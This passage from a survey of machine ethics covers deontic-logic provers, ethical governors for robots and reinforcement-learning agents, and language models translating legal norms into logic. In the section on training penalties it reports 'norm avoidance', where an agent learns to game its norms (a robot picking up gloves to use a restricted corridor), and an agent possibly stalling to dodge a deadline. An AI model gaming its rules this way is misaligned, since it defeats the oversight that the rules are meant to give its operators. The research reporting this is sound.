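| HOL with embedded logics | Any logic whose truth conditions a designer can define in it | Undecidable |

A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and in co-NP if it can check a proposed counterexample in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which include all those in NP, co-NP and Σ₂ᵖ. These classes describe the hardest cases, so everyday rulebooks may be much easier to reason about.

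HOL's undecidability is less of a handicap than it sounds. A problem in propositional SDL is still decidable after translation into HOL, and Isabelle's tools can pass it to specialised solvers. A more expressive logic can also shorten proofs. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* describes an inference by the logician George Boolos from five axioms. Its shortest proof in the kind of first-order system that most provers use is too long to write down in this universe, but provers finish in milliseconds when a person supplies one higher-order definition.

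Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that logic programming, the family to which answer set programming belongs, is not expressive enough for the doctrine of double effect. They acknowledge two earlier implementations of the doctrine in logic programming, but object that these lack proper operators for knowledge and intention. This is a good reason to avoid logic programming for judging motives, but it matters less for a ward rule about drug doses, which doesn't refer to anyone's state of mind. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* offers one intermediate option, a quantifier-free logic for norms that depend on beliefs.

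Nobody has compared the speed of these systems on a common set of problems. Govindarajulu and colleagues wrote that they could not directly compare ShadowProver with other provers because no similar system existed. Benzmüller and colleagues had the same difficulty with their provers for dyadic logics with quantifiers. The published times come from different tasks, so a robot's designer should time the candidate provers on the rules the robot will use.

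A sensible arrangement is to use an expressive prover while drafting the rules and a rule engine once the robot is working. During drafting there is time to search for contradictions and inspect countermodels, but a working robot needs an answer within a known time. The designer must then check that the simpler rules give the same verdicts as the original theory, at least in the cases that matter most.

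A working robot also receives contradictory information. One sensor may report that a patient is asleep while another reports that she is awake. If a classical prover takes both reports as facts, it can derive any conclusion, even if the ethical code is consistent. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, regard such conflicts as virtually inevitable when many artificial agents report to one decision-maker. They propose a reasoner that weighs the arguments by strength and revises its conclusions as new reports arrive.

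## Ethical governors for robots and learning agents

A theorem prover's output affects a robot only if another part of the robot acts on it. Most designs for ethical machines therefore have one component, the controller, that proposes actions for ordinary reasons, such as reaching a destination, and a second, the ethical governor, that permits, blocks or ranks them. Because the governor is separate, engineers can add norms even to a controller that nobody fully understands.

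The designs differ in when they apply norms. A governor can veto an action after the controller has chosen it, or remove or rank options beforehand. Designers can also build norms into training, so that a controller learns to avoid forbidden actions by itself.

| Design | Where the norms enter | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Arkin's military governor | After the choice | Block an attack, or change the weapon and aim |
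| Winfield's consequence engine | Before the choice | Rank the simulated outcomes of each action |
| Normative supervisor | Before the choice | Remove forbidden actions from the list |
| Normative restraining bolt | During training | Subtract a penalty for each violation |
| GRACE | Before the choice, with a check afterwards | Fix the permitted types of action and block anything else |

### Arkin's governor for military robots

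Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, report that researchers generally credit Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. Arkin's group designed this system, an ethical governor, for armed robots and named it after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the robot's controller and its weapons and examines only lethal actions.

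Each norm is a record that lists its type (prohibition or obligation), its origin, a plain-English description, and a logical condition. For example, the ban on attacking cultural property has the condition "the target has been identified and is near a cultural landmark". Norms from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, where changing them requires two-key permission. The rules of engagement for a mission go into short-term memory.

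When the controller proposes an attack, the governor proceeds as follows:

1. It converts sensor data and mission information into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone".
2. It tests every active prohibition, and blocks the attack if the condition of any of them is true.
3. It tests the active obligations, and blocks the attack if none of them requires it.
4. It searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination that would destroy the target with the least collateral damage, and discards any combination that violates a prohibition.
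5. It compares the expected damage with a limit that rises with the military importance of the target, and blocks the attack if every combination exceeds the limit.

The third step is stricter than Bringsjord and colleagues' proposal, which required only a proof that an action is permissible. Arkin's robot may kill only when a rule obliges it to. The drawback is that a commander who wants to allow attacks on convoys has to write the rule as a duty to attack them.

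The governor contains very little deontic logic. In the prototype, the conditions are formulas of ordinary propositional logic, and "prohibition" and "obligation" are labels that determine which test applies. The program never derives one norm from another, so Ross's paradox and the Good Samaritan paradox can't arise. Someone has to write each exception into a condition, and any prohibition overrides any obligation.

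Arkin's group demonstrated the governor in simulation, with a drone whose controller tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral inside a kill zone. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. No rule prohibited the attack and one required it, so the governor searched for a way to carry it out. It found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The target was important enough to allow a low level of collateral damage, so the attack went ahead.

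These scenarios show that the program applies its rules as written, but they leave out the hardest part of the problem, describing the situation. Dennis and Fisher point out that Arkin's group assumed accurate identification of targets "despite the fog of war", and that its scenarios gave the governor this information in advance. The design requires a minimum level of certainty about a target, but this does not protect against a classifier that assigns high certainty to a wrong identification. If the drone mistook mourners for soldiers and its map omitted the cemetery, it could kill them unlawfully even if every later step worked correctly.

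The limits on collateral damage raise a similar problem. The prototype took them from a table of hypothetical values, with five levels of military importance and four levels of damage. Whether an attack is proportionate is one of the most contested judgments in the law of war. In this design, whoever fills in the table makes that judgment before anyone knows the circumstances.

Dennis and Fisher also distinguish reactive governors, which veto or rank the actions that another component suggests, from proactive ones, which can propose actions of their own. A veto is enough only if doing nothing is acceptable. That is usually true of a weapon, but a hospital robot that stands still may let a patient fall. Arkin later worked on a proactive governor that monitors conversations between caregivers and people with Parkinson's disease, who often lose control of their facial muscles and so give fewer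 of the cues that caregivers rely on. The governor does nothing unless its rules call for an intervention. When it detects a sign of trouble, such as a raised voice, it selects a spoken remark or a gesture.

### Winfield's consequence engine

Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a governor for robots that may need to rescue someone. Before the robot acts, the governor's consequence engine simulates each available action, including how nearby people are likely to move, and scores the outcome for everyone involved. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a case in which a person is walking towards a hole. An outcome scores 0 for anyone who is safe, 4 for anyone in a collision and 10 for anyone who falls in.

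| Robot's action | Score for the human | Score for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to its destination | 10 (falls into the hole) | 0 |
| Step into the human's path | 4 (collision) | 4 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine allows the robot's ordinary safe actions. Otherwise, it selects the action with the least harmful outcome for the human. Here the robot steps into the human's path, although it normally avoids collisions.

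Winfield's group tested the idea with small, simple robots called e-pucks. One e-puck tried to reach a target while avoiding a hole. Others played humans and headed for the hole, but turned aside if something got in their way. The first robot never fell in. When there was one "human", the robot diverted it every time. When there were two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. According to Dennis and colleagues, the results depended on noise and on the starting conditions, which affected which "human" moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both.

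The drop in performance from one human to two suggests that demonstrations with a single person in danger can be misleading. A governor may rank the outcomes correctly and still be unable to bring about the best one.

The consequence engine is closer to ranking outcomes than to deontic logic because it contains no norms. Its designer gives a collision a score of 4 instead of writing the rule "do not collide with people". When the robot knocks into someone to save them, the system therefore has no record that it broke one rule for the sake of a weightier one. The scores resemble Hansson's ranking of worlds, and one could define the robot's obligations as whatever is true in the best available outcomes. But Hansson's logic lets people state obligations and ask which rankings would make them true, while the engine's users must supply a ranking before they can find out what it requires.

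The e-pucks ranked actions by a weighted sum of progress towards the target, danger to the robot, danger to the humans and distance from them. In such a sum, enough progress can outweigh a danger to a human unless the designer chooses weights that prevent it. Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine so that they could verify it by model checking, and their version compares the considerations in order. It keeps only the actions that are best for humans, narrows these to the ones that are best for the robot, and then picks the one that brings the robot closest to its target.

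Even this version adds up the harms to different people. With the scores above, knocking into three people has a total harm score of 12 and letting a fourth fall into the hole has a harm score of 10, so the robot would let the fourth person fall.

ETHAN, a system for uncrewed aircraft that Dennis and Fisher also describe, ranks plans by the principles they violate. A planner labels each plan with its violations, such as a collision with people or a breach of the rules of the air, and a policy for the situation determines which violations are worse. ETHAN still ranks plans, but it represents the norms explicitly, so an investigator can find out which principle the aircraft violated and why.

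All these governors depend on the options they receive. A later version of the consequence engine ran on humanoid Nao robots, where simulating every possible action was impractical, so the controller generated only a limited selection. Dennis and Fisher observe that the controller must then have been using ethical considerations to generate the options. If the selection never includes stepping between a person and a hole, the governor can't select that action. In 2018 the Bristol researchers were working on an ethical layer that could request more options when none was good enough.

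### A supervisor for a game-playing agent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It produces a policy, a function that selects an action in each situation. The policy contains no explicit rules, so an engineer can't add a norm by editing it. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues instead placed a reasoner between a trained agent's policy and the agent's view of its situation.

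They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze with two ghosts and earns 10 points for each food pellet, with a bonus of 500 for eating all the pellets. It loses 500 points if a ghost catches it. After it eats a "power pellet", the ghosts become scared for a while, and it can eat them for 200 points each. They added a "vegan" norm that forbids eating ghosts.

The agent can only move in four directions or stop, and none of these actions is called "eating a ghost". The supervisor therefore needs constitutive norms, which specify that one thing counts as another. Moving north counts as eating a ghost if there is a scared ghost within one cell of the square to the north. The ban on eating ghosts then becomes a ban on moving north. At each step:

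1. The agent sends the supervisor its situation and its possible moves.
2. The supervisor translates them into facts and rules of defeasible deontic logic.
3. A theorem prover, SPINdle, derives which moves the norms forbid or require.
4. The supervisor removes the moves that do not comply, and the policy chooses the remaining move with the highest expected reward.
5. If no move complies, the supervisor selects the "lesser evil" and records the violation.

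To find the lesser evil, the supervisor supposes in turn that each move is obligatory, counts the rules that then apply, and subtracts the number that are defeated. It picks the move with the highest score, and the policy breaks any ties. The score does not reflect how serious a violation is. It also depends on how the programmer divides the norms, since splitting one prohibition into two equivalent rules makes breaking it count twice.

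In the first trials, a Pac-Man that had learned to hunt ghosts ate none in 100 games under the "vegan" norm, which forbids eating ghosts. For *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues then ran 1,000 games under each of several sets of norms.

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
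| Vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| "Vegetarian" (only blue ghosts forbidden) | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| Vegan, with the power pellets also forbidden | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Vegan, with the areas around them also forbidden | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The vegan norm reduced the number of ghosts eaten from about 1,740 to 43 in 1,000 games, and Pac-Man won almost as often as before. In the supervisor's records, nearly all the remaining violations happened when Pac-Man was stuck in a corridor between two scared ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues proved that the only other situation without a compliant move is a dead end with a ghost at its entrance. The reasoning was fast. SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average, and finding a lesser evil took about 46 milliseconds.

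The early vegetarian trials exposed a different kind of failure. If Pac-Man and a blue ghost entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment, the ghost became scared and Pac-Man ate it in a single step. The supervisor worked correctly, but its rules considered only the state of the game before the move, when the ghost was not yet scared, so they did not forbid the move.

The last two rows of the table show how much adding norms hurts the performance of a policy that does not account for them. In the final row, Pac-Man cannot win because the forbidden areas contain food it must eat. In the row above, it can still win but usually loses, partly because the ban creates more places where the ghosts can trap it. The policy also keeps recommending the forbidden cell. When the supervisor removes that move, the second-best move may be to stop, so Pac-Man waits there until the situation changes or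 a ghost arrives. A delivery robot could get stuck in the same way outside a corridor it is not allowed to use.

The design doesn't depend on a particular logic. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* rebuilds the supervisor with answer set programming and tries it on the same game.

### Norms as penalties in training

A policy that learns with the norms in force can take them into account when planning. Neufeld and colleagues compare their supervisor with an earlier system by Noothigattu and colleagues, which learned to avoid ghosts during training. That system ate 0.03 ghosts per game over 100 games and scored slightly higher on average than the supervised Pac-Man. The two approaches therefore perform about equally well on a simple norm.

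*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) moves the supervisor into training, where the agent receives penalties for the violations the supervisor detects. The norm required Pac-Man to be benevolent, and eating a person counted as not being benevolent. The learning method could handle only a miniature maze with one ghost.

In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) penalise violations rather than reward compliance, because a norm that doesn't currently apply is trivially satisfied. A ward robot that earned a point for every minute without a violation could earn more by making its rounds last longer. Their normative restraining bolt represents each violation as a formula about events over time. A small automaton tracks the events, and the agent loses points when the formula becomes true. This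 puts into practice Anderson's definition of obligation as what one must do to avoid a sanction.

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) combines the bolt with neural networks, which can handle far more situations. It adds two norms to the vegan one. The first requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, which conflicts with the vegan norm and takes priority over it. The second is a contrary-to-duty obligation to pause for a turn after eating a ghost. PPO and DQN in the table are two standard learning algorithms.

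| Norms in training | Algorithm | Ghosts eaten per game | Games without the required early ghost | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 73% | 85% |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.005 | (no such norm) | 89% |
| Vegan and early ghost | PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 82% |
| Vegan and early ghost | DQN | 0.09 | 41% | 18% |
| Vegan, early ghost and pause | PPO | 1.10 | 3% | 90% |

When the norms conflict, the best Pac-Man can do is eat exactly one ghost, and the PPO agent comes close to this. It also obeys the contrary-to-duty norm almost perfectly, failing to pause about three times in 1,000 games. The paradoxes from earlier sections cause no trouble here because the agent derives nothing from its norms and is simply penalized for events such as eating a ghost and not pausing.

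Under the conflicting norms, the DQN agent broke the early-ghost norm in 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%, so in about half the games it broke neither norm. It could satisfy both only by playing so badly that its score never reached 100 and the deadline never arrived. The figures don't show whether it had learned to stall or merely lost early.

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) calls a related problem "norm avoidance", in which an agent learns to game its norms. Suppose a hospital bans robots from a corridor unless they are carrying supplies. A robot might learn to pick up a box of gloves whenever the corridor is a short cut. Neither a penalty nor a veto would stop it, because it never violates the norm.

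Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, trains an agent supervised by advisers representing different stakeholders. The advisers' arguments determine whether a norm applies in the current context, and the agent learns from the resulting judgments. Because writing these arguments by hand is laborious, a separate algorithm extracts them from data. Alcaraz tested each component and proposed a way to reduce norm avoidance.

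Penalties have to be the right size, so Neufeld and colleagues tried 100 settings for each set of norms. For the vegan norm alone, they arrived at a penalty of 1,637 points, about eight times the reward for eating a ghost. Giving one norm absolute priority can also cause problems. If avoiding collisions always comes first, a self-driving car should never leave the garage, because any journey carries some risk. The 2026 method accepts slightly more violations of an important norm if this greatly reduces violations of a lesser one. That is sensible for small risks, but somebody still has to decide how many minor violations are as bad as one serious violation.

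A policy trained with penalties can look ahead and avoid corridors where ghosts might trap it, which the supervisor cannot do because it checks only a single move. But a programmer can change the supervisor's rules between games, whereas a new penalty requires new training, and training a single policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core. The trained policy also doesn't show which norm led to a given move. The two approaches were tested in different mazes, so their violation rates are not comparable. A robot could use both, with penalties to make violations rare and a supervisor to catch most of the rest.

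A learned model can also replace the governor's own rules. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a language model to estimate from a written description whether a robot arm's task is unethical. If the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position. The model classified about 73% of descriptions correctly but missed 419 of the 1,285 unethical ones, about a third. A governor with that error rate would need another safeguard.

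### GRACE

Jahn and colleagues, whose therapy assistant served earlier to show how priorities can come from decided cases, combine control before the choice with a check afterwards. Their architecture, GRACE, has three modules:

- The Moral Module applies default reasons and their priorities to the situation, and produces a list of permitted types of action.
- The Decision-Making Module contains the original AI system. It picks a specific action that it expects to serve its task and to belong to a permitted type.
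- The Guard checks the specific action and blocks it if it doesn't belong to a permitted type.

The framework distinguishes types of action from specific actions because people have reasons to protect someone's privacy or to report a danger, but not to generate one string of words rather than another. A human or institutional adviser observes the results and, when objecting, states which action was wrong, what type of action was expected and why.

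In the therapy case, the assistant does nothing when a patient says he will hurt himself, because it must protect data about his location. The Guard allows this because doing nothing doesn't disclose any data.

When the adviser objects, the Moral Module works out where the fault lay. If reporting had been on the list, the Decision-Making Module and the Guard would have been at fault. Because the list didn't include it, the Moral Module adds a reason to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above every reason that applied in this case. Data protection was the only such reason, since the patient had expressed no wish.

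The assistant therefore has no ranking to apply when the patient later asks it not to intervene and the list contains both "report the risk" and "do not intervene". If the Decision-Making Module decides to report and dials a number, the Guard can block the call because the number doesn't belong to an emergency service. If the module decides to do nothing, the Guard allows this. In the most dangerous case, the outcome thus depends on what the Decision-Making Module decides, even though the architecture is meant to contain that module.

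The Guard's test, as Jahn and colleagues define it, also has a gap. An action passes if it belongs to at least one permitted type, which works when two duties conflict but not when both can be met. Suppose a patient gives his address and asks not to talk about his family. The assistant should respect both his privacy and his request, yet a reply that kept the address private and asked about his mother would pass. The test must distinguish types that are alternatives from types that the assistant must satisfy together, and a plain list doesn't contain that information. Horty's extensions, on which the Moral Module builds, could supply it, because each extension groups the conclusions that hold together.

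Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, as evidence that GRACE is feasible. They are developing a full implementation. Once it is finished, they plan to measure how much the moral constraints slow the system and reduce its performance, and how reliably the system follows them in new situations.

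## Translating written norms into logic with language models

The provers and governors of the last two sections need rules already written in a formal language, and writing them is slow. Horner and colleagues report that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages of legal text a day, with a serious risk of burnout. The estimate is anecdotal, but they cite an experiment that confirmed it, which Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) describe in *Explainability by design*. At that rate, a 300-page hospital manual would take one person 60 to 75 working days, and every revision would add more.

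Mistakes can also be expensive. Australia's automated "robodebt" system, which searched for overpaid welfare recipients, contained legal errors, and the government raised hundreds of thousands of false debts. The resulting settlement was worth more than A$1.8 billion, according to *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023).

Suppose a ward manual contains this rule: "Nurses may give opioids and sedatives at night only with a doctor's approval, except as section 12 provides." A translator has to make at least five decisions:

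- Vocabulary: which phrases become atoms, the basic statements that the logic treats as true or false. "Gives an opioid or a sedative" could be one atom or two.
- Scope of conditions: whether "at night" applies to both drugs or only to sedatives.
- Modality: whether to write a permission or a prohibition. The rule contains the word "may", but its main effect is to forbid giving the drugs without approval.
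- Exceptions: whether to build section 12 into the rule's condition or write a separate rule that defeats this one.
- Cross-references: which atoms this rule must share with the translation of section 12, so that one can affect the other.

A language model can make all five decisions in seconds. Benchmarks such as DeonticBench test a different task, which is answering questions about obligations directly. It is hard to tell whether a model's decisions are correct, partly because human translators disagree with each other.

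### One clause of a telecommunications code

Horner and colleagues worked with the complaint-handling rules of the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code. In their basic pipeline, a language model cuts the text into short snippets, splitting any list of more than two items. They then use a second prompt, with three worked examples, to have a model define the atoms, find the if-then structure, identify the modalities and write the rules in defeasible deontic logic. People grade the results.

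Clause 8.2.1(a)(xiv) contains the ban on closing complaints discussed earlier. Its four exceptions are the customer's consent and compliance with clause 8.2.1(c), (d) or (e), so a complete translation has five rules:

1. complaint ⇒ O ¬close
2. complaint, consent ⇒ P close
3. complaint, complied with (c) ⇒ P close
4. complaint, complied with (d) ⇒ P close
5. complaint, complied with (e) ⇒ P close

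One incomplete version contained only the four permissions. Without the first rule, a program would find nothing that prohibits a supplier from closing a complaint.

The models often gave rules too many conditions, too few or the wrong ones. In one experiment, the output had a more elaborate ban in place of rule 1:

¬consent, ¬complied with (c), ¬complied with (d), ¬complied with (e) ⇒ F close

Horner and colleagues call the extra conditions unnecessary, but the conditions are also harmful. If the supplier's records don't show whether the customer consented, the reasoner can't establish the first condition. The ban with the extra conditions then doesn't apply, and the supplier may close the complaint, even though Rule 1 forbids closing it unless one of the exceptions applies.

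The models also mishandled cross-references. They created sensible atoms for compliance with clause (c) and neighbouring clauses, but didn't use them when translating those clauses. The reasoner could therefore never derive that the supplier had complied, and rules 3 to 5 had no effect. When given a list of earlier atoms, the models reused them more, but often in the wrong places.

The pipeline also leaves out the superiority relation. If the customer consents, rules 1 and 2 conflict, and the reasoner derives neither the ban nor the permission, as happened with the unranked traffic rules. A machine that must prove an action permissible before taking it would then leave the complaint open, so somebody has to specify that rule 2 defeats rule 1.

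### Scores against a reference translation

The test set had 22 snippets, which experts had translated into 52 reference rules. Precision is the share of a model's rules that match a reference rule, and recall is the share of reference rules that the model found. Here a match requires the same meaning in both the conditions and the conclusion.

| Set-up | Rules produced | Matches | Precision | Recall |
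|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all snippets at once | 36 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, trained further on 44 other snippets | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |
| o3, one snippet at a time | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one snippet at a time | 47 | 31 | 66% | 60% |

The set-up with the highest precision missed 23 of the 52 rules, partly because it merged facts that needed separate rules. The model given further training had the best balance, but a fifth of its rules still had no match. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

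Every atom that needed a modality label received the correct one. An early prompt had turned the permission to close a complaint into an obligation, but the error disappeared as the prompt improved. Words such as "must" and "may" usually signal the modality, but the conditions of a rule can be spread across several clauses.

Some of the apparent errors are faults in the reference. The code requires a supplier to explain its priorities to customers who are unhappy with the time limits and to those who ask for urgent treatment. The reference covers only the first group, so models that wrote correct rules for the second lost precision. Models also lost precision when they expressed one reference rule as several equivalent ones.

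### Coders who disagree

Witt and colleagues asked three legally trained research assistants, all with experience of coding legislation, to translate parts of the Australian Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic. In the first week, the assistants worked alone on four sections. In the second, they spent two hours agreeing on a vocabulary and then worked alone on three other sections. The researchers compared the results as written, and again after tidying names, verb tenses and rule structure. For each pair of assistants, they divided the number of shared items by the average number of items the two had written.

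| Average agreement | First week | Second week, shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms as written | 4% | 58% |
| Atoms after tidying | 40% | 85% |
| Rules as written | 0% | 1% |
| Rules after tidying | 17% (pairs: 11–29%) | 39% (pairs: 27–53%) |

Horner and colleagues cite this experiment to show that an encoding depends on who writes it, but they mix up some figures from the two weeks. The tidying dealt mostly with form, so it may have missed equivalent rules with different structures. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because there were only three coders and the sections differed between weeks. Even so, coders who had agreed on their terms wrote mostly different rules.

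Some of the differences were only in the level of detail. For the exception that covers research and study, one coder used a single atom where another used eight, including separate atoms for lecturing and teaching. Other differences affect the verdict. One provision gives copyright owners an exclusive right over certain rentals, but not for computer programs. One coder made "not a computer program" a condition of the right, while another wrote a general rule and a stronger exception. Witt and colleagues regard both as technically sound. But if nobody has recorded whether a work is a computer program, the right follows from the second version but not from a strict reading of the first.

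Training can increase agreement between coders. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) describes a method that fits every atom to one of five sentence patterns, such as subject-predicate-object. Two groups of four students in Dhaka learned it. While the researchers monitored them, the groups' rules agreed 87% as written and about 97% in meaning. When they worked unmonitored on other sections, agreement fell to 18% and 38%. The monitors belonged to the team that proposed the method, so the high figures may partly reflect their guidance. Agreement also doesn't show that the groups interpreted the law correctly.

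These results undermine the idea of a single correct reference translation. Horner and colleagues point out that every encoding of a law is an interpretation, and that in some jurisdictions only courts can give an authoritative one, and only for the provisions that come before them. A model's score therefore measures how closely it agrees with one team's interpretation.

The same problem arises outside law. In *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) give three translations of "Every student passed some exam". The first relates students to exams, the second uses a single property, "passed some exam", and the third adds grades. All three can be correct, but only the third can represent a student's grade, and the second can't represent which exam the student passed. Brunello and colleagues recommend giving the model a vocabulary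 with stated meanings, then testing whether its formula is logically equivalent to the reference. This removes disputes about names, but Witt's coders also disagreed about the rules themselves.

The best model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.74. Pairs of human coders with a shared vocabulary scored 0.27 to 0.53 on an agreement measure that uses the same formula. These figures don't show that the model interprets law better than lawyers do, because the texts differed and Horner and colleagues matched rules by meaning. The model had also trained on other parts of the same reference translation, so it could learn the style of the team that wrote it.

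### Traffic rules and data protection law

For *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) translated 20 rules about solid white lines on roads, taken from German court decisions, into the programming language Prolog. Their prompt made GPT-4.1 first identify the driver, the action, the modality and any exceptions, then describe the road scene in words, and only then write and explain the code. This produced 15 correct translations, compared with 12 from direct translation with 19 worked examples and 11 from starting with a version of the rules in a restricted English designed for logic.

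The staged prompt succeeded on four rules where direct translation failed, and failed on one where direct translation succeeded. With so few rules, that difference could be chance. The errors are more informative:

- Direct translation wrote "and" for "or" in a rule about lanes marked for going straight ahead or turning left.
- No method captured why a driver in a narrow lane must not start to overtake, namely that overtaking would mean crossing the line.
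- Vague terms stayed vague. The code contained an atom for a safe distance, but nothing specified how far that is.
- "Stop until the light turns green" tended to become a ban with no end, because Prolog has no built-in operators for time.

Grading each rule's translation separately can also miss conflicts between rules. One of the 20 rules forbids drivers from crossing a solid white line, and another allows it when the line marks the edge of the road. Both translations can be correct and still conflict, because together they forbid and permit crossing an edge line. Zin and colleagues found that the generated code did not consistently establish which rule prevails.

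Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) built checks into the translation process in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*. One model takes an article of the European data protection regulation and drafts a realistic case with a yes-or-no question, a formal rule and a list of facts. A program then computes the answer. Four other models score the case, the form of the rule, the logic and the legal accuracy from 0 to 100, and the first model revises its draft until the average passes 70.

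In total, 400 samples passed, and six annotators chose 120 of the clearest for closer review. Nguyen and colleagues don't report what share of these was wrong, but they describe failures that had survived every automatic check:

- A medical provider could lawfully process employees' health data. The formal rule extended this exception to the employer's personnel department, which had no such right.
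- A customer asked for a copy of her data. The rule made proof of identity a condition of having the right at all, when it is only a step before the company hands over the data.
- A company planned to switch to pre-ticked consent boxes. The extracted facts described its existing, lawful website instead of the planned one.

In some runs, the model extracted no facts, which made the computed answer match an expected "no". The averaging is also a weakness, because a sample that scores 0 for legal accuracy and 95 on each of the other three criteria still averages 71 and passes.

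### Choosing the logic to suit the task

A translator also has to choose a target logic. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) compares four logics on 103 short arguments, 47 of which concern bioethics. Each argument has premises, a conclusion and an explanation that connects them. A language model translates all three, and the proof assistant Isabelle tries to derive the conclusion. If the proof fails, the model rewrites the explanation and the process repeats, up to three times.

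| Logic | Arguments proved with GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| SDL | 78% |
| Carmo and Jones's logic | 75% |
| System E | 51% |
| First-order logic | 40% |

First-order logic nevertheless did best on common-sense arguments, so the results support matching the logic to the subject. They don't show that SDL best captures the meaning of ethical arguments, because the model had fewer opportunities for error in SDL. The SDL prompt let a single letter stand for a whole action, whereas the first-order translations had to spell out events and their participants.

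A successful proof may also depend on a premise that the model added. In one argument, a patient confused by fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the conclusion is that you ought to treat him. The proof succeeded only in Carmo and Jones's logic, where GPT-4o had added the premise that the duty to promote wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal isn't autonomous. This is a reasonable moral view, but the original explanation included only the claim that the reason to treat remained. A pipeline that repaired a hospital's rulebook in this way could add rules that the hospital had never adopted.

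### Checking a translation

In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025) distinguish sameness of meaning from the computable tests people use as a substitute for it. No such test detects every kind of error.

| Check | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax: does the reasoner accept the rules? | Malformed rules | Well-formed rules with the wrong meaning |
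| Consistency: can all the rules hold together? | Contradictions | Missing rules, and wrong rules that contradict nothing |
| Test cases: do the rules give the expected verdicts? | Errors that change a tested verdict | Errors in untested situations, and errors that cancel out |
| Back-translation: does the formula, put back into English, match the original? | Changed modalities, lost conditions | Undefined terms, broken cross-references |
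| Expert review: does a specialist accept the rules? | Misread law, exceptions that reach too far | Oversights, and readings on which specialists differ |

Suppose a translation of the telecommunications clause omits the general ban on closing complaints. The remaining rules are well formed and consistent. The four permissions sound much like the original when translated back into English, so a hurried reader might accept them. A test case exposes the error. The customer hasn't consented and the supplier hasn't complied with anything, yet the program doesn't flag closing the complaint as a violation.

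The broken cross-reference is harder to find because the permission works if the tester enters "complied with clause (c)" as a fact. The fault appears only when the test starts from the actions that clause (c) requires. A simple program could also flag any atom that appears in a rule's condition but no other rule or record can establish.

An accurate translation can still fail a consistency check. If the hospital manual contradicts itself, a faithful translation into SDL will be inconsistent too. Brunello and colleagues note that a solver can identify the formulas responsible for a contradiction, and a person can then compare them with the original text.

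Some systems automate back-translation by turning a formula into English, turning the English into a second formula and having a solver compare the two. If the model dropped a condition when it first translated the norm, the condition will be missing from both formulas, and they will match. The check also misses vague terms, because an atom named "safe distance" becomes "safe distance" again in English.

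Of these checks, only expert review revealed the misplaced medical exception, but experts make mistakes too. FOLIO, a widely used collection of sentences and formulas, contains translations written by experts and checked with a theorem prover. Brunello and colleagues report that a later study of part of it found many ambiguous or incorrect formulas. Nguyen's annotators each reviewed different samples, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed.

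At least two people should therefore review the rules that matter most, comparing the verdicts on particular cases as well as the formulas. If they disagree about a statute, it may take a court to settle the question. If they disagree about a hospital's ward rule, the hospital can ask the person who wrote it and reword the rule before anyone translates it again.

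## How well language models reason about obligations directly

Translating a rule into logic is worth the trouble only if a language model can't read the rule and apply it directly. A hospital could give a model its ward manual and ask, before each action, whether the manual allows it. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes governing AI agents this way, by having them consult written rules before every consequential action and then proceed, change the plan or call a human. Organisations already write their rules in ordinary language, and a model can interpret them in context, so nobody has to choose atoms or settle the scope of a condition in advance. This also avoids the translation errors described in the last section.

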